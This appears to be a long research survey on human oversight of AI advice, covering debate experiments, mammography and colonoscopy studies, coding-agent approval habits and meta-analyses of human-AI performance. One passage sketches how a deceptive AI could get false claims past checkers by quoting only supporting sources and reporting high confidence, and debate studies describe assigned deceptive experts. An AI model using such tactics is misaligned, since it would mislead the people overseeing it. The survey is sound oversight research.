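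A critic's comments may be as hard to judge as the original answer. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person decides between them. Each system is meant to expose the other's false claims, so that telling the truth becomes the best way to win. This works only if it is easier to refute a lie than to tell one convincingly.

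*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tested the idea with human debaters, most of them from New York University's debate team. The judge chose between two answers to a question about a science fiction story that only the debaters had read. Debaters could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotations, which the software marked as genuine. The judge could ask questions and decide when to stop, but lost points for each extra round.

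In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the judge talked to one expert, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies. Judges could almost never have guessed the answer beforehand, so both methods were much better than no help. Debates were also about a third shorter than consultancies.

Consultants are deliberately wrong half the time, unlike ordinary assistants, so consultancy is a harsh comparison but a useful test of deception. Michael and colleagues attributed 52% of judges' errors in consultancies to experts who obscured the relevant evidence. In debates, they attributed 46% of errors to an honest debater who missed an important argument or quotation that a more skilled debater might have used.

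When GPT-4 was the expert, debate no longer had an advantage. Judges scored 78% after debates and 80% after consultancies. GPT-4 was less helpful than the human experts as a debater, but its deception was easier to detect when it was a consultant. Michael and colleagues suggest that the model was not yet good enough at arguing or deceiving. If so, more capable models would make debate more useful and a single dishonest adviser more dangerous.

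Akbir Khan and colleagues offered some support for this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). They used language models as debaters on questions from the same collection of stories. According to McAleese and colleagues' summary of the paper, judges tended to be more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive.

In these story experiments, debaters had information that the judge could not look up. Jain and colleagues note that debate has helped judges little when they have the same information as the debaters. In their own fact-checking study, one of the nine aids was a pair of AI reports, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and one that it was not. Raters who saw both were right 64.9% of the time, compared with 67.3% without help, a difference that chance could explain. The opposing reports did not cause over-reliance, perhaps because raters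 ignored them.

However, that was a weak form of debate. The reports did not answer each other, the researchers had not trained the model to argue both sides, and raters had twice as much text to read as with any other aid. The experiment shows that putting two arguments side by side is not enough, but it provides little evidence about debates in which the judge can ask for a reply.

Judges may also have strong opinions about a question, which experiments with obscure short stories don't test. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested AI debate and consultancy, in 448 sessions each, on claims about COVID-19, using judges who held either mainstream or sceptical views. Both groups were more accurate after debates. Among judges with mainstream views, consultancy increased confidence in an answer that was wrong both before and after the session in 20.0% of cases, compared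 with 9.9% for debate. The benefits of debate were smaller for sceptical judges.

### Breaking a task into steps

Designers can also divide a judgement into smaller ones that a person can check separately. Gaole He and colleagues tested this for fact-checking in *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025), with a workflow that shows the intermediate steps of a decision instead of only a final verdict. According to Jain and colleagues' summary, such workflows can reduce blind over-reliance but may introduce under-reliance.

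An overseer who checks more steps has more chances to find a real mistake, but also to doubt a step that is sound. For example, if she wrongly doubted one sound step in 20, she would doubt at least one step in a check with six sound steps about 26% of the time. Whether she then rejects a correct conclusion depends on whether she can investigate the step she doubts, so the number of steps alone does not determine how often she makes that error.

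In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tried a related method as part of a follow-up to the DeepMind study, also led by Jain. They used 1,886 questions on general and specialist knowledge, long texts and deception. More than 420 crowd workers took part, and the AI was GPT-5-mini, a small model from OpenAI.

On the questions the study used to test combinations of human and AI answers, the AI was right 68.9% of the time and the workers' majority vote 49.9%. Sending the cases where the AI was uncertain to people raised accuracy to 69.3%, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, so even a perfect method of choosing between their answers could have reached only about 78%. The AI's confidence was also a poor guide to which questions it got wrong and people got right.

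The researchers then tested two aids on questions where the AI was least confident. One showed people the AI's two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's 37.7%, a difference of less than one question out of 122. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points on questions the AI got right and by 5.3 on those it got wrong, but only the first gain was statistically significant.

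Xu and colleagues interpret this as over-reliance. But on the questions the AI got wrong, the workers did no worse than before, whereas the fact-checkers did worse when they saw the AI's reasoning and verdict. The aid failed to help the workers catch errors, but overall it didn't make them miss errors they would otherwise have caught. The researchers did see some harm in individual cases, such as workers who settled on the AI's first suggestion when the second was correct.

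With the other aid, the AI split each question into subtasks, about nine on average, and people answered the ones it was unsure about. This raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long texts but lowered it by about 42 on graduate-level science questions. Both changes come from small groups of questions, so their exact sizes are unreliable.

The aid did not help overseers detect deception, because the subtasks did not cover it. When an AI in a conversation gave gardening advice, the subtasks were about gardening, and none involved checking whether the AI was behaving suspiciously. Dividing a task into easier parts works only if one of the parts contains the problem, so an overseer could answer every subtask correctly and still miss the deception.

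### Skilled overseers, unknown answers and misleading aids

Jain and colleagues and Xu and colleagues recruited crowd workers with no particular expertise in the subjects they judged. An expert might benefit from an AI's search results without needing its verdict, or might recognise mistakes in its reasoning that a crowd worker would accept. Given the results from the third wave of the fact-checking study, it is risky to assume that an aid that works for beginners will also work for experts. The contractors who reviewed code were more experienced, but McAleese and colleagues say that some other people could surely have outperformed the models.

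All these experiments also used questions with known answers, because researchers could not otherwise have measured accuracy. Developers most want help with questions where even experts can't easily tell whether an answer is right. Jain and colleagues expect experiments to become harder as models improve, since people who can supply reliable labels will be harder to find. Methods that work on checkable questions may still help with uncheckable ones, but measuring accuracy on checkable questions can't confirm that they do.

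The fact-checking AI and CriticGPT made mistakes, but nobody had built them to mislead their users. A deceptive AI could get a false sentence accepted by quoting only the sources that support it, and every quotation would still be genuine. It could also report high confidence, so that human raters would never see the case. The debate experiments include deliberate deception, but the researchers assigned it and the judges knew to expect it. *LLM Wardens* (2026) describes a possible defence, in which a separate AI watches a person's conversation with a possibly misaligned model and privately warns the person. The person then has to decide how far to trust the second AI.

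Practice in AI companies may also differ from these experiments. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) says there is no documented case of a leading AI developer using such scalable oversight methods in production. Companies don't publish everything they do, so some may have tried them.

Jain has left Google DeepMind to continue this work at Sampura Research, a nonprofit he co-founded in 2026. Bloomberg's *Former Google Researchers Are Planning AI-Human Hybrid to Prevent Rogue Models* (2026) reports that Sampura has about $11 million in grants and pledges. It plans to build "judges" that combine people and AI to assess the behaviour of other AI systems, and to compare them publicly with human reviewers and AI-only judges. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, doubts that general benchmarks can show whether a system is safe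 in a particular use. Jain and his co-founder, Joshua Jacob, accept that AI may eventually be the best judge of AI, but they want to test what people can add before anyone rules them out.

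## Evidence from working practice

The fact-checkers and code reviewers in the previous section worked on tasks that researchers had set up, so the researchers knew the right answers. In ordinary work, researchers usually don't have the right answers, and they can't see what the same overseer would have done without the aid. But ordinary work has real consequences and goes on long enough for people's habits to change.

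Breast screening provides some of the best evidence because health services track the women they screen and eventually learn about many of the cancers that readers missed.

### Two generations of screening software

In 1998 US regulators approved software that marked suspicious areas on mammograms. Radiologists were supposed to read the images before looking at the marks. Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, later paid clinics extra for using the software, and most adopted it.

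In 2007, Joshua Fenton and colleagues published a study of computer-aided detection software, using records of 429,345 mammograms from 43 American facilities, seven of which introduced the software during the study. At those seven, specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, which means 30 more unnecessary recalls per 1,000 healthy women, and biopsies became about 20% more common. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but chance could explain the rise, and the number of cancers found per 1,000 mammograms barely changed.

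Those radiologists were new to the software and might have learned in time to ignore its false marks. In 2015 Constance Lehman and colleagues studied 625,625 digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009, when the software was already in routine use. Readers caught 85.3% of cancers with it and 87.3% without it. Specificity was almost the same, so the extra false alarms had disappeared, but the software still showed no benefit.

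Lehman and colleagues also compared how the same 107 radiologists performed with and without the software. Their odds of catching a cancer were about half as high when they used it. The estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval for the odds ratio from 0.29 to 0.97, and the patients may have differed, since a radiologist might have used the software at one clinic and not at another. Still, the result is consistent with the NHS experiment described at the start, where readers missed more of the cancers that the software had left unmarked.

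The Swedish MASAI trial used newer software differently, to determine how many radiologists read each examination. In the control group, two radiologists read each one, as is usual in much of Europe. In the other group, an AI first scored each examination from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. Two radiologists read those that scored 10, and one read the rest. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

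Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) published the trial's final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. The results cover interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not find and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening, or within two years of the last one. The size of each group comes from The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, and the numbers of cancers found at screening come from an earlier analysis of the same trial.

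| | AI-supported screening | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists in the AI group also did 44% fewer readings, according to ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026). That is a little more than one reading per woman instead of two.

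The researchers set out to show that the ratio of the interval cancer rate in the AI group to that in the control group was below 1.20. The ratio was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so AI-supported screening is probably not much worse on this measure, and may be better. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reports a 12% reduction as a finding, but a difference of that size could easily arise by chance (*p* = 0.41). The claim about aggressive cancers is similarly weak, because the researchers present the counts of invasive interval cancers, 75 in the AI group and 89 in the control group, only as a description.

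The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant, but it comes mostly from the extra cancers found at screening. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, which turned up afterwards. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group than in the control group, but the rates imply only about 11 fewer interval cancers (about 82 compared with 93). If both groups had had 93 interval cancers, sensitivity would still have risen to 78.4%. Some of the extra cancers would presumably have caused symptoms after the two years, so finding them early may have helped, but others might never have caused any.

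### Why the two results differ

The newer software is probably better at finding cancer. The older programs looked for features that engineers had designed by hand, and they marked many healthy areas. The newer ones learn from large collections of mammograms.

The workflow changed at least as much. In the United States, one radiologist read each mammogram with or without the software, so the software could only give her more to consider. In Sweden, it determined how many radiologists read each examination, which saved work on those with low scores and kept a second radiologist for those with high scores.

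The readers were different too. The American radiologists in Fenton's study recalled nearly 10% of healthy women before they had the software, while the Swedish ones recalled 1.5%. The Swedish software might not produce the same results in a country where one reader checks each mammogram and recalls are frequent.

MASAI also provides little evidence about the individual reader. The trial randomly assigned women to a workflow, and everything in the workflow changed at once. Readers may have found the extra cancers because of the marks, because they searched harder when they saw a high score, or because the two readers of the high-risk images disagreed.

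As in the NHS experiment, readers may even have become worse at finding what the software missed. If the software marked 90 of every 100 cancers, readers could have reached the trial's sensitivity of 80.5% by catching 80.5% of marked and unmarked cancers alike, or by catching 85% of the marked ones and only 40% of the rest.

The overall figure is what matters to a woman choosing which kind of screening to attend, but someone who trains the readers needs to know which group those readers resemble. Researchers could partly answer this by checking, for each of the 82 or so interval cancers, what score the examination had received and whether the tumour was already visible. The trial also had no group in which the AI made every decision, so it can't show whether the radiologists improved on the AI.

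### Colonoscopy with the aid switched off

In a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Several hospitals now use software that draws a box around possible growths on the screen as the camera moves. Researchers usually judge the doctors by their adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma. Unlike sensitivity, this rate also depends on how many of the patients have adenomas.

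Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. They compared colonoscopies performed without AI in about the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

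The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so few people would have expected their unaided performance to change in three months. If the software caused their performance to fall, it reduced the skill of the doctors who are supposed to notice when it misses something.

A before-and-after comparison can't establish that, because other things changed at the same time. Most importantly, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022. This freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of diagnostic colonoscopies, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The later patients might simply have had fewer adenomas.

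The recorded differences between the patients don't seem large enough to explain the fall. The later group was slightly younger, which should lower detection, but also included more men, which should raise it. Doctors found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and 14.8% of younger ones. The share of older patients would have had to fall by about 29 points for age alone to lower the overall rate by 6 points, but the median age fell only from 62 to 59. The association also held after adjustment for age and sex. However, the reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of patients, and patients from a waiting list can differ in unrecorded ways.

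Colonoscopies done with AI in the later period had a detection rate of 25.3%, which is also below the 28.4% from before the software arrived, although that difference was not statistically significant. If patients in the later period had fewer adenomas, the detection rates with and without AI would both be lower. Budzyń and colleagues prefer the explanation that the doctors got worse and the software made up for only part of the loss.

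Earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of software that helps doctors detect adenomas during colonoscopy. A meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials put the benefit at 8.1 percentage points, but if the doctors in those trials also used AI on other patients, their unaided work may have suffered, which would make the software look better by comparison. A US Veterans Health Administration study, *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and colleagues, 2026), largely avoids this problem because it compared whole facilities, and doctors at the control sites did not receive the devices. The study covered over 334,000 colonoscopies at 42 randomly selected facilities with the devices and 97 without, and detection improved whatever the doctor's level of skill (Calafiore, 2026, *AI lifts adenoma detection across all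 skill levels*).

So weaker control groups do not fully explain the benefit, though it may not appear everywhere. In a German trial of 914 patients at private practices, which ReachMD describes, the software did not significantly raise detection. A trial of that size could miss a modest gain.

It is unclear whether the fall in Poland was a loss of skill. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to the software become less motivated and less focused without it. A doctor might reverse that change in attention within a day by deciding to look harder, whereas lost skill would take practice to recover. The published letters about the study cite an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which doctors moved their eyes less when the software was on, as though waiting for it to point something out. This fits the attention explanation better, but the experiment concerns colonoscopies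 with the software, and the fall in Poland was in colonoscopies without it.

In one of those letters, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) object to treating any such change as damage. They argue that doctors who no longer scan every frame may spend that effort on exposing more of the bowel wall or deciding which growths matter. In their view, this shift becomes dangerous only if nobody maintains the skills needed when the software is absent or wrong. They propose that hospitals schedule sessions without AI and record performance with and without it separately. In the study, the number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy barely changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after), but these growths were too rare for this result to be very reassuring.

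Budzyń and two colleagues replied that they meant their work to generate hypotheses rather than settle the matter. *Augmentation or erosion?* found no other direct evidence of deskilling from medical AI.

A longer study did not find the same decline. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed one hospital for three years after the hospital put the software in half of its examination rooms. The study matched 2,356 patients examined with the software to 2,356 similar patients examined without it. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas kept up a higher detection rate in the rooms without the software, and the weaker doctors' rates stayed about the same.

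Critics of this study pointed out that doctors found 31 invasive cancers in the group without the software and 16 in the group with it. In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), Okumura's team attributes this mostly to unmeasured differences between the groups, since the cancers averaged 20 mm across and software is of little use for finding something that large. That is plausible, but it also means that matching had not made the groups alike. The main result depends less on the matching because it comes from tracking detection over time in the rooms without software.

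Neither study followed a comparable group of doctors who never used the software, so neither can separate its effect from other changes over the same months or years. At most, the Polish result suggests that unaided performance can fall quickly, and the later one shows that it need not. The results of other studies also conflict. Orzeszko and colleagues report that trainees who used the software early in their training did better colonoscopies later, the opposite of deskilling. Trainees had less skill to lose, and the boxes may have taught them what to look for.

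### Certified software that saved time

An aid that saves time can be worth adopting even if accuracy stays the same. In 2026 Kremer, Schlicker and colleagues tested this with Prof. Valmed, a language model that European regulators have cleared for medical diagnosis. The preprint on their trial, ALLIANCE, has not been peer reviewed. MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) reports the trial's main results.

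The researchers recruited 82 doctors from seven institutions in Germany and Norway and gave each of them three written cases. A randomly chosen half used Prof. Valmed. The others could use anything except a language model, according to the trial registration that Syfrah reproduces. Because the cases were written, the trial is closer to an advice experiment than to a study of working practice, but the doctors were practising clinicians and hospitals can buy Prof. Valmed.

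| | With Prof. Valmed | With usual resources |
|---|---|---|
| First diagnosis right, before any help | 22.2% | 23.3% |
| First diagnosis right, after help | 33.3% | 35.0% |
| Right diagnosis among the top three | 49.2% | 39.2% |
| Time per case | 94 s | 206 s |

*AI did not improve doctors' diagnostic accuracy* (Yesil Science, 2026) reports the doctors' accuracy before they had any help. Doctors who used the software improved by 11 percentage points, but those who looked things up in the usual way improved just as much. Without this second group, the software would have looked responsible for the gain.

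Using the software raised the doctors' accuracy from 22% to 33%, but it raised their average confidence more, from 39% to 57%. The software alone was also right 33.3% of the time, so the doctors who used it added nothing to its accuracy on average. This would be expected if many of them adopted its first suggestion, and the researchers report substantial over-reliance and little under-reliance.

Two-thirds of the users called the software trustworthy and more than 80% said they would use it again, but only 36% found it easy to correct mistakes when using it.

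The accuracy figures are fragile because the trial used only three cases. A system that always solved one case and never the other two would score 33.3%, but it might do far better or worse on another set. All three diseases were rare, and only about a quarter of the doctors were rheumatologists. The trial could also have missed a true 10-point difference between the groups in either direction.

The time saved is much clearer, at nearly two minutes per case. Its value depends on how doctors use it. A doctor who spends that time examining the patient instead of reading might become more accurate, but a trial with written cases cannot measure this.

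### How people supervise coding agents

Software companies have unusual evidence because their products record what users do. A coding agent is a language model that edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. It normally asks for permission before it acts, but the user can switch on automatic approval.

Anthropic studied the records of its own agent, Claude Code, in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). New users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

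Approving fewer actions therefore doesn't have to mean less oversight. A programmer who approves each action works as a gate, while one who lets the agent run and stops it when something looks wrong is monitoring it, in the sense used at the start. Some of the rise in interruptions is to be expected from this switch, because a programmer who is asked about every action can refuse it, and refusals don't count as interruptions.

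For the same reason, the higher interruption rate doesn't prove that experienced users watch more carefully. People also interrupt an agent because it is slow, or because they already have what they need. Users who stay for 750 sessions may have differed from others from the start, and they probably give the agent different work.

The records don't include the number of harmful or mistaken actions that nobody stopped, so they can't be used to calculate the catch rate for either kind of user. Someone who approves 300 actions a day at a glance may catch fewer errors than someone who lets them all run without approval and reads the finished code closely. But the second person may discover that files were deleted only when it is too late to recover them. Which approach works better depends on whether the damage is reversible and whether the result is easier to check than the steps.

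Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, draw a similar distinction, which they take from Baum and Laux. A person whose approval a process needs before it can produce anything is part of that process, while an overseer stands outside it and can correct it. Faas and colleagues argue that routine approval is not oversight. By that standard, a new user who clicks "yes" to every approval request is overseeing the agent no more than an experienced user who has turned the requests off.

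### Three months of checking an AI tutor's conversations

Faas and colleagues also studied the overseer's job after the novelty wears off. In a statistics course at a German university, 159 students were given an AI assistant to help with weekly exercises. Over three months, eight tutors read records of the conversations and commented on anything the assistant should have done differently. Each tutor had to review at least five conversations a week, alongside teaching and marking.

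The researchers attended the tutors' weekly meetings, ran two workshops and handed out four questionnaires. The tutors found the work tolerable and felt free to do it in their own way. They complained that it was repetitive, that they had little contact with the students or one another, and that they couldn't see whether their comments had any effect.

They had good reason for the last point. The lecturer wanted to check the quality of the comments before students used a changed assistant. The model was therefore updated from the comments only once, and a tutor could report a fault in October and see it again in November.

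The researchers then changed the interface in six ways. A filter that let tutors choose which conversations to read made the task more interesting, and a feature for sharing examples with other tutors gave them a sense of working together. The tutors still doubted whether the work mattered. Faas and colleagues conclude that no interface could have fixed this, because nothing linked the tutors' comments to the assistant's behaviour.

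These problems could affect performance as well as morale. An overseer who never learns what happened to her corrections can't tell which were right, and has less reason to look closely at the next case. The study did not measure how many of the assistant's mistakes the tutors caught, so it doesn't show whether this happened. It involved only eight people on one course, and the same researchers designed the changes and assessed them.

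Volume also limits this kind of oversight. If each student had one conversation a week, the required reviews would cover about a quarter of them. A tutor who reads every word of her five conversations still can't catch a mistake in one that nobody opened. The filter may help or hurt, depending on whether the conversations tutors find interesting are also the ones where the assistant makes mistakes.

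### The Patriot shootings

Accident records cover the cases where oversight failed worst. On 23 March 2003, in the first days of the Iraq war, a Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. Patriot is an American air defence system that tracks flying objects by radar and classifies them with software. It can fire by itself or leave the decision to its operators.

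According to the UK Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry, the software classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and showed it heading straight for the battery. The crew sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically but got no answer, probably because the Tornado's equipment had lost power. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired.

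The crew's evidence was weaker than it seemed. The board found that the software's criteria for such missiles were too broad, because they covered weapons from all over the world rather than only those Iraq was likely to have. The battery was also waiting for some of its communications equipment, so the crew lacked the wider picture of air traffic that could have shown them a friendly aircraft returning. Their training had focused on recognising threats and had not prepared them for false alarms. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as it turned.

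A day or so later, an American F-16 pilot fired at a Patriot radar that seemed to be targeting him, and damaged it without hurting anyone. On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported that Patriot operated largely automatically and that its operators had learned to trust the software. A heavy missile attack might leave no time to operate it any other way. In Iraq, however, there were few missiles and many friendly aircraft. The coalition flew about 41,000 sorties within range of some 60 Patriot units, and the Board estimated that there were millions of chances to misjudge a friendly aircraft. With two million chances, an error rate of one in a million would be enough to produce two shootings.

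The Tornado's attackers accepted a wrong classification, which is over-reliance as defined here. But they also checked it in the way they knew, and the check failed for an unrelated reason. A more suspicious crew would have had to wait while an apparent missile flew towards them, and if it had been real, waiting could have killed them. Knowing how rarely such a warning was true in that war would probably have helped the attackers more than a general distrust of the machine.

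### What incident reports can and cannot count

Mistakes that end without an accident are much more common. In aviation, pilots and others can report them confidentially to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System in return for some protection from penalties. In 1994 Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and Kurt Korte went through reports about automation. Of the incidents in which they suspected over-reliance, 77% involved a probable failure to monitor.

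This shows that professional pilots make the same mistakes as students in simulator experiments. The 77% figure describes only incidents that the researchers had already picked out because over-reliance seemed to play a part, so it doesn't measure how often pilots fail to monitor or what share of incidents automation causes. The researchers also had to infer what had gone wrong from accounts written afterwards, when the outcome was known and it was easy to identify the pilot who should have noticed the problem.

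The reports are an uneven sample of what happens in the air. Crews can't report that the autopilot misled them if they never realise it, and they may not bother to report an error they notice within seconds.

Calculating a rate of harm would also require knowing how often crews used the aid and how many accidents it prevented. Twenty incidents would be alarming in 10,000 flights but not in ten million. When a warning makes a pilot pull up in time, there is no accident to investigate, so an aid that caused 20 accidents and prevented 200 can leave the same accident file as one that caused 20 and prevented none.

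The Patriot record is more complete than most because the army also counted successes. According to the Defense Science Board, Patriot units engaged all nine of the ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and very probably destroyed every one. Nobody could have done that by hand. But even this record leaves out the times when a crew doubted the software's warning about a friendly aircraft and held their fire.

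## Meta-analyses and what they can show

Unlike incident reports, experiments have a comparison group. A meta-analysis averages the results of many experiments, usually giving more weight to the more precise results. To put different measures on one scale, researchers often use Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation of individual scores, with a small correction for small samples.

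If scores follow a bell curve, a *g* of 0.64 means the average person with AI scores higher than about 74% of people without it. But *g* also depends on how much people's scores vary. A gain of 5 percentage points is a *g* of 0.5 if the standard deviation is 10 points and 1 if it is 5, so the same aid can look twice as effective in a group whose scores vary less.

### The average over 106 experiments

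Vaccaro and colleagues, whose definitions of augmentation and synergy appear in the first section, began with 5,126 papers and kept 74. These papers, published between January 2020 and June 2023, described 106 experiments, which gave 370 effect sizes. To be included, an experiment had to report how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone, and how well people did with the AI.

| Comparison | Average *g* | 95% confidence interval |
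|---|---|---|
| People with AI against people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| People with AI against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| The same, for choosing between options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, for creating content | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

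People did better with AI than without it, but on average they did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The gain over unaided people is the less impressive result because people can get it simply by following all the advice of an AI more accurate than they are, as *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Steyvers and Kumar, 2024) points out.

Using the better of the human and AI scores as the baseline slightly exaggerates the losses. Suppose people and an AI are both truly 75% accurate, and an experiment measures each with a standard error of 2 points. The better of the two measured scores will average about 76.1% by chance, so a combination that is also 75% accurate would seem to lose about a point. This matters only where people and the AI are close in accuracy, so it can't explain a loss as large as −0.54.

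Sampling error explains only about 2% of the variation in the synergy results, and the rest comes from differences between the experiments. The average of −0.23 is therefore of little use to a hospital that wants to know whether its radiologists will outperform their software.

### Who is stronger, and who has the last word

The largest difference in the table is between experiments where people outperformed the AI and those where the AI outperformed people. The bird images and fake hotel reviews described earlier show the same pattern. The AI was 73% accurate on both tasks. With its help, people's accuracy rose from 81% to 90% on the birds and from 55% to 69% on the reviews, which was still below the AI's own accuracy.

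These figures allow a rough check of Vaccaro and colleagues' suspicion that people who are better at a task also know better when to follow the AI. It assumes that each case had two possible answers, that people's errors were independent of the AI's, and that people never changed an answer the AI agreed with. Under these assumptions, people would have disagreed with the AI on 36% of the birds and chosen the right answer in 86% of those cases, compared with 61% if they had always kept their own answer. On the reviews, they would have disagreed with the AI in 48% of cases and chosen the right answer in 60% of those, compared with 69% if they had always followed the AI.

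So the bird-watchers probably chose well between their own answers and the AI's. Their skill may not be the only reason, because the two tasks also differ in how easy answers are to check. Someone who doubts the AI's label can look at the bird again, while a fake review may contain nothing that gives it away. Some participants also saw a description of how accurate the AI was on that type of case, which would help more if they could recognise the types.

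Another explanation is that the results depend on who makes the final decision. In more than 95% of the systems in the meta-analysis, a person decided after seeing the AI's output. So when the AI was stronger, the weaker party usually made the final decision. People tend to keep their own answers, as they did in the six medical experiments, and this does little harm when those answers are usually right. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need more experiments in which people advise and the AI decides.

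Researchers have also rarely tried assigning separate parts of a task to people and AI in advance. Only three of the experiments did this. Their four effect sizes averaged 0.22, but the interval runs from −0.42 to 0.87, so it is unclear whether this approach helps or hurts. The DeepMind fact-checking study, which achieved synergy by sending people only the cases where the AI was unsure, came too late to be included in the meta-analysis.

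### The dispute over explanations and feedback

Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference, and they suggested that researchers spend less effort on both. That advice would be a mistake if explanations help under some conditions and harm under others. Average accuracy can also stay the same while the kind of error changes, as in the experiments where explaining the AI's answer helped when it was right and hurt when it was wrong.

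Berger and colleagues reanalysed the same 74 studies and argued that most gave people no chance to learn. In a typical study, participants had one session with no practice and 30 cases (the median), and never learned which answers were right. Only ten studies included conditions with outcome feedback, where participants saw the right answer after each case.

| Condition | Effect sizes | Average *g* against the better of the two | 95% credible interval |
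|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations with feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |
| Explanations without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |

A 95% credible interval contains the true value with 95% probability, given the data and the statistical model's assumptions. The loss without feedback is fairly clear, but the gain with feedback could be zero. The estimated difference between the two conditions is 0.60, with a credible interval from 0 to 0.94. In studies without explanations, feedback made no detectable difference.

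A reasonable explanation for this result is that someone who sees an AI's reasons and then learns that its answer was wrong can notice which kinds of reasons go with wrong answers. Without that feedback, she can judge the reasons only by how convincing they sound.

But the comparison is correlational, as Berger and colleagues acknowledge. None of the studies gave feedback to a random half of its participants. Researchers may have given feedback mainly on tasks that people can learn quickly, and people might have done well with AI on those tasks even without feedback. The direction of the result stayed the same when Berger and colleagues controlled for other study features one at a time. Still, the 24 effect sizes come from at most ten studies, and one or two unusual studies could have produced much of the difference.

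They claim more broadly that the information needed for synergy is often available. When researchers combine independent human and AI judgements with a statistical formula, the result commonly beats both. This suggests that many of the losses come from how people use advice, and people can learn to use it better. In the three studies with trial-by-trial data, Berger and colleagues found that participants moved towards a better AI over time only if something on the screen helped them tell when it was right.

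Feedback is also much easier to give in a laboratory than in work such as cancer screening, where it can take years.

### Clinicians with language models

Meta-analyses in medicine mostly show the same pattern. Liu and colleagues pooled 52 studies of clinicians working with AI, according to *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*. AI generally helped the clinicians, but the two together outperformed both clinicians alone and AI alone less often than expected. Clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when the clinician or the AI finished first and handed the case to the other.

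Most of that work predates language models. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, looked for studies comparing clinicians who used a language model with clinicians who didn't. They found only ten peer-reviewed studies up to June 2025, and could pool two or three for any one outcome.

| Outcome | Studies | Difference with a language model | 95% confidence interval |
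|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of diagnosis or interpretation | 2 | 1.59 times as high | 0.08 to 32.74 times |
| Combined score for diagnosis and management | 2 | 4.9 points higher | 0.7 to 9.1 points |
| Time taken | 3 | 0.4 minutes longer | 4.2 shorter to 5.0 longer |

The interval for accuracy is too wide to be useful. It includes a 32-fold improvement, but clinicians who are right half the time alone can't become more than twice as accurate with any aid. The combined score did improve significantly, but Wang and colleagues would expect a new study's result to fall anywhere from 32 points worse to 41 points better, which is too wide a range for a hospital to plan around.

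They also report that language models improved the quality of clinical documents, but factual error rates remained at about 26% to 36%. A clinician may therefore approve a well-written note that contains a false statement, and the good writing may make the note harder to doubt.

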